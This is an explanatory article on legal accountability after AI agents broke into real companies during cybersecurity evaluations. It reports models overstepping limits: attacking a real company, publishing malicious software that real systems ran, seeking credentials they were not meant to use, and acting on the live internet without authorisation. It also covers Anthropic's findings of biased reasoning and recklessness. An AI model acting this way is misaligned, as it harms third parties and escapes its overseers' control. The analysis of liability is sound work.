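Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta later attributed its model's intrusion into another company to a "misconfiguration" during testing, and that Google made a similar disclosure. A misconfiguration is a human error, and the word points to ordinary carelessness by whoever set up the test. It doesn't identify that person or explain why the model attacked a company that nobody had asked it to attack.

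### Anthropic's changing account

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Each model was told to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network, and its prompt wrongly said that it had no internet access. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The third broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

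In July, Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model. (A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools.) Similarly, if an employer wrongly tells a human security tester that the network is closed, and the tester attacks a real company believing this is part of the exercise, most people would blame the employer. Anthropic therefore largely cleared the model and blamed the people who had arranged the test. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said the misconfiguration was "inside a third-party evaluation environment", which sounds more like the contractor's mistake.

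In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth break-in, from January, and withdrew part of the July account. Anthropic had relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It now said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model discounted evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness, in which it kept pursuing its task when this could cause harm.

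The evidence came mainly from Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software. Researchers restarted it from points partway through the incident and edited what it could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when it saw unambiguous evidence that they were real. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the history were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system.

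Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is compatible with blaming the model, because either a sealed network or a more careful model would have prevented most of the harm. A human tester who ignored plain evidence would deserve some of the fault, which would reduce the employer's share. But Anthropic also trained Claude, so blaming the model instead of the network still leaves Anthropic with most of the fault, although it might help Irregular, which didn't train Claude.

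A plaintiff's lawyer could also cite the company's own list of missed precautions. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped, and that a prompt naming the permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. None of these would have made the test less informative. Foreseeability is harder to judge. Anthropic had already reported milder versions of this behaviour, such as a model searching for user credentials it was not supposed to use, but its pre-release testing had not revealed anything this severe.

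On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further incident that "misconfiguration" can't explain. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, and the testers had given it internet access on purpose. If anyone was careless, it was in deciding to trust the model with that access.

### Intent under the hacking law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The statute also lets victims sue.

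An AI agent can't commit this crime because it isn't a legal person. American law generally holds a company criminally responsible for crimes its employees commit on the job, but an employee has to commit the crime first. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have chosen the targets or wanted the break-ins. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent "may intentionally be doing something", that intention would be hard to attribute to the company. Anthropic's work on what Claude believed would therefore do little to prove this crime. It matters mainly as evidence of what the engineers should have expected.

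A prosecutor could try to combine what different employees knew, as an appeals court let jurors do in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) to decide what a bank knew. By that method, OpenAI knew in early July both that agents had reached the internet in May and that it was about to restart the tests. But knowing that agents might get out isn't the same as intending them to enter Hugging Face, and other courts have doubted that combining employees' knowledge can establish intent.

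Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, see a way around this in the statute's recklessness clause. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and an outside connection could count as reckless disregard of a known risk. However, the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must still be intentional, so the clause is difficult to apply to a company that did not intend its agent to break in.

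The firm also cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), which is probably the closest precedent. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many computers. He hadn't meant to crash them, but the court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he intend the unauthorised access. His program spread without further instructions, as an AI agent might. But he designed it to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI told its models to hack inside an exercise. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

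In many areas of law, people are also treated as intending results they know are practically certain, even if they don't want them. Anthropic found three incidents in its 141,006 runs. If a company repeated the whole programme with the same risk, the chance of at least one more incident would be about 95%, which is close to certain. But the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* generally doesn't treat this statistical knowledge as intent unless the likely victims are a particular person or a small group. Without that limit, every large construction company would be treated as intending the injuries it knows will happen on its sites.

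Federal prosecutors show little sign of testing these theories. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack, but an order can't change what the statute requires. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should go after people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the companies' accounts describes anyone creating a model with that intention.

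### Whether recklessness should be enough

Even if current law doesn't cover these companies, perhaps it should. Criminal law already punishes drunk drivers for an earlier choice, and when an agent picks its own targets, the company's equivalent choice is to turn off a safeguard or leave a route to the internet open. If the law requires a person to have chosen the target, then the more a company leaves to the agent, the lower its risk of prosecution. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department does have statutes for a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents".

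The best objection is that these were safety tests. A company removes the safeguards to learn how dangerous the underlying model is, and if its staff might go to prison, it could test less or write less down. But recklessness normally requires knowingly ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, so an honest mistake about a network setting wouldn't count. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to remove a safeguard, along with the risk assessment, because that record can be a defence. A company can also measure hacking ability in a sealed environment, so a rule aimed at poorly sealed environments needn't stop the tests.

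The civil and criminal liability that senators from both parties called for on September 30, 2026, would change the law. Law360 describes it as liability for "misuse" and gives attacks by rogue agents as an example of what it should prevent, but such attacks differ from misuse. Nobody misused the models that attacked Hugging Face, at least in the ordinary sense. A statute that covered only misuse could miss the incidents that prompted it, while one that covered any harmful act by an agent might make the careless technician in the backup case a criminal. Congress had passed neither kind of statute by early December. Tucker also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed a "liability exemption", which he said the AI labs were asking for.

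### The suits against OpenAI

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not sued OpenAI. Instead, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on September 29. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive thanked the company in OpenAI's announcement. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

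LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes to be accessed" one. The last phrase helps LASST because it doesn't require OpenAI to have done the hacking itself. The statute gives the right to sue mainly to the computer's owner, so LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge a business practice because it breaks some other law. To do that, LASST must have lost something itself, and it says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes LASST's argument more plausible.

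The complaint also invokes California's ban on the autonomy defence, but the ban may help LASST less than the publicity suggests. It applies where the AI is alleged to have harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. More importantly, OpenAI can argue that it didn't know the agents were in Hugging Face's systems, without claiming that they acted autonomously. LASST has to prove that OpenAI knew.

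LASST alleges that people at OpenAI caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Wilful blindness usually means that someone strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's August chronology is better evidence of suspicion than of deliberate avoidance. One team saw the warning signs and another didn't learn of them in time, which sounds more like bad communication. Internal messages might show otherwise. LASST is seeking court orders against future intrusions, not damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

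California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on November 16, and he doesn't have to show that he lost anything. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Part of his case is that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices, a claim that doesn't depend on the agent's intent because people at OpenAI wrote its safety promises.

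The other part is public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. The attack on Hugging Face is over, so Bonta stresses the danger of another one. Wilf-Townsend, a legal scholar quoted in MLex (2026), thought it made sense for states to look to flexible older laws such as public nuisance but a mistake to conclude that they make AI-specific rules unnecessary.

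The state also wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and any profits from the practices. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants together would owe up to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a violation for each person who saw a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. No ruling appears to have been reported in either suit.

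### Tigers, dogs and the second escape

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to the owner of a tiger. If the tiger gets out, he told Tucker, "you are responsible for not putting a lock on that cage". He added that he wasn't sure the models were quite tigers without locks.

The law is harsher than his comparison. In most American states the keeper of a tiger pays for the injuries it causes even if the cage had an excellent lock, because tigers are dangerous by nature. An owner of an ordinary pet is traditionally liable without carelessness only after learning that this animal has an unusual dangerous tendency. Lawyers call this the one-bite rule, although a lunge or a complaint from the postman can be warning enough. (California and many other states have stricter rules for dogs.)

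If the law treats AI agents like tigers, a company is responsible for an agent's first escape whether or not it was foreseeable. That seems too harsh for most agents, since a booking assistant isn't dangerous by nature. It's more reasonable for a model that the company has told to hack with its safeguards off, because the company is measuring how dangerous the model is.

If AI agents are more like dogs, the question is which incident counts as the first bite. OpenAI called July's attack unprecedented, but its agents had been getting onto the internet since May. Anthropic's first known incident was in January, though the company didn't find it until August. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, so it can hardly say its agents had a clean record until then. But the wider search that followed covered about 481 million transcripts, and few courts would expect anyone to have read that many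 routinely.

One model's past behaviour might also be a poor guide to what the next model will do. Anthropic tested this by building a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. Even so, a company that has measured a 30% rate can't plausibly tell a jury that it had no idea its new model could do this.

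Publicity extended the warning to other developers. After July 21, any developer running similar tests knew that models could get out and attack strangers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, responding to Bonta, said the suit singled the company out over "a challenge that has been identified by every major AI lab". If every lab has identified the problem, none of them can call the next break-in unforeseeable, though OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment is fair.

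### Who ends up paying

Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. In July the company had written that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The two statements are consistent, because Anthropic promised only to fix a test environment, not to pay for other people's losses.

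A contract can determine how a developer and its contractor split damages. Suppose a hacked company spends $300,000 on repairs, and a California jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the contractor. California keeps joint liability for financial losses, so the victim can collect everything from the developer. The contractor's share is $120,000, but if the contract caps its reimbursement at $50,000, the developer bears $250,000. The cap doesn't change the victim's award. A developer that publicly blames its contractor may therefore recover little from it.

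Insurance depends even more on how the parties describe the event. California law bars insurers from covering losses that the insured caused wilfully, but lets them cover negligence. If a victim proves that a developer knowingly caused the break-in, the insurer might therefore not pay. Proving carelessness instead keeps the insurance available, but the developer can then point to the victim's own security. Anthropic reported that its models got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Jurors could reduce an award for negligence on that ground, though not normally one for deliberate harm.

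The victim's own cyber insurer may pay first. It can then usually take over the victim's right to sue, so it may sue a business partner that the victim would rather not sue, unless the victim has already given up the claim. Some general liability insurers have begun to exclude harm from generative AI, so their customers would have to buy special cover or bear the risk themselves.

### When "the model went rogue" helps the company

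The explanation that an AI agent acted on its own helps a company most against a charge of deliberate hacking. If no person wanted or expected the intrusion, the company can accurately say so, and it probably lacks the intent that the federal statute requires.

Pointing to the AI's autonomy helps a company answer a charge of carelessness only if the company had controls that a careful developer would have trusted and the model defeated them in a way nobody had reason to expect. OpenAI can make that argument about the first escape in May, which involved a weakness in another company's software. The argument is much weaker for July, after agents had already escaped and brought down a server. Anthropic can hardly make it, because its models didn't have to defeat anything to reach the internet. If a company's only barrier was the model's good behaviour, its report that the model behaved badly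 describes a test without adequate controls. The participants who read about an AI hacking a bank seem to have reasoned similarly, since they blamed its developer heavily even when the AI chose the crime.

The explanation also affects developers and deployers differently. A developer that calls its model misaligned is describing a fault in something it trained. A deployer that bought the same model, tested it sensibly and limited its access could use the same explanation to shift some of the responsibility to the developer. In the backup case, the storage business might say that the model went rogue. That would be a reasonable argument if the developer had seen similar deletions in testing and not disclosed them, but the business would still have to explain why there was no confirmation prompt.

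OpenAI's and Anthropic's candour may increase their legal risk. LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's technical report and from an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The rules that often keep repairs made after an incident out of evidence may not cover the investigation that led to those repairs. A company that publishes a frank account of its failures therefore supplies much more evidence against itself than one that writes only "misconfiguration". Aviation has a partial solution. Federal law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although its investigators' factual findings can still be used as evidence, so the board can name a cause without deciding who pays. Nothing similar protects METR's work, and Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for a further investigation of the four incidents.
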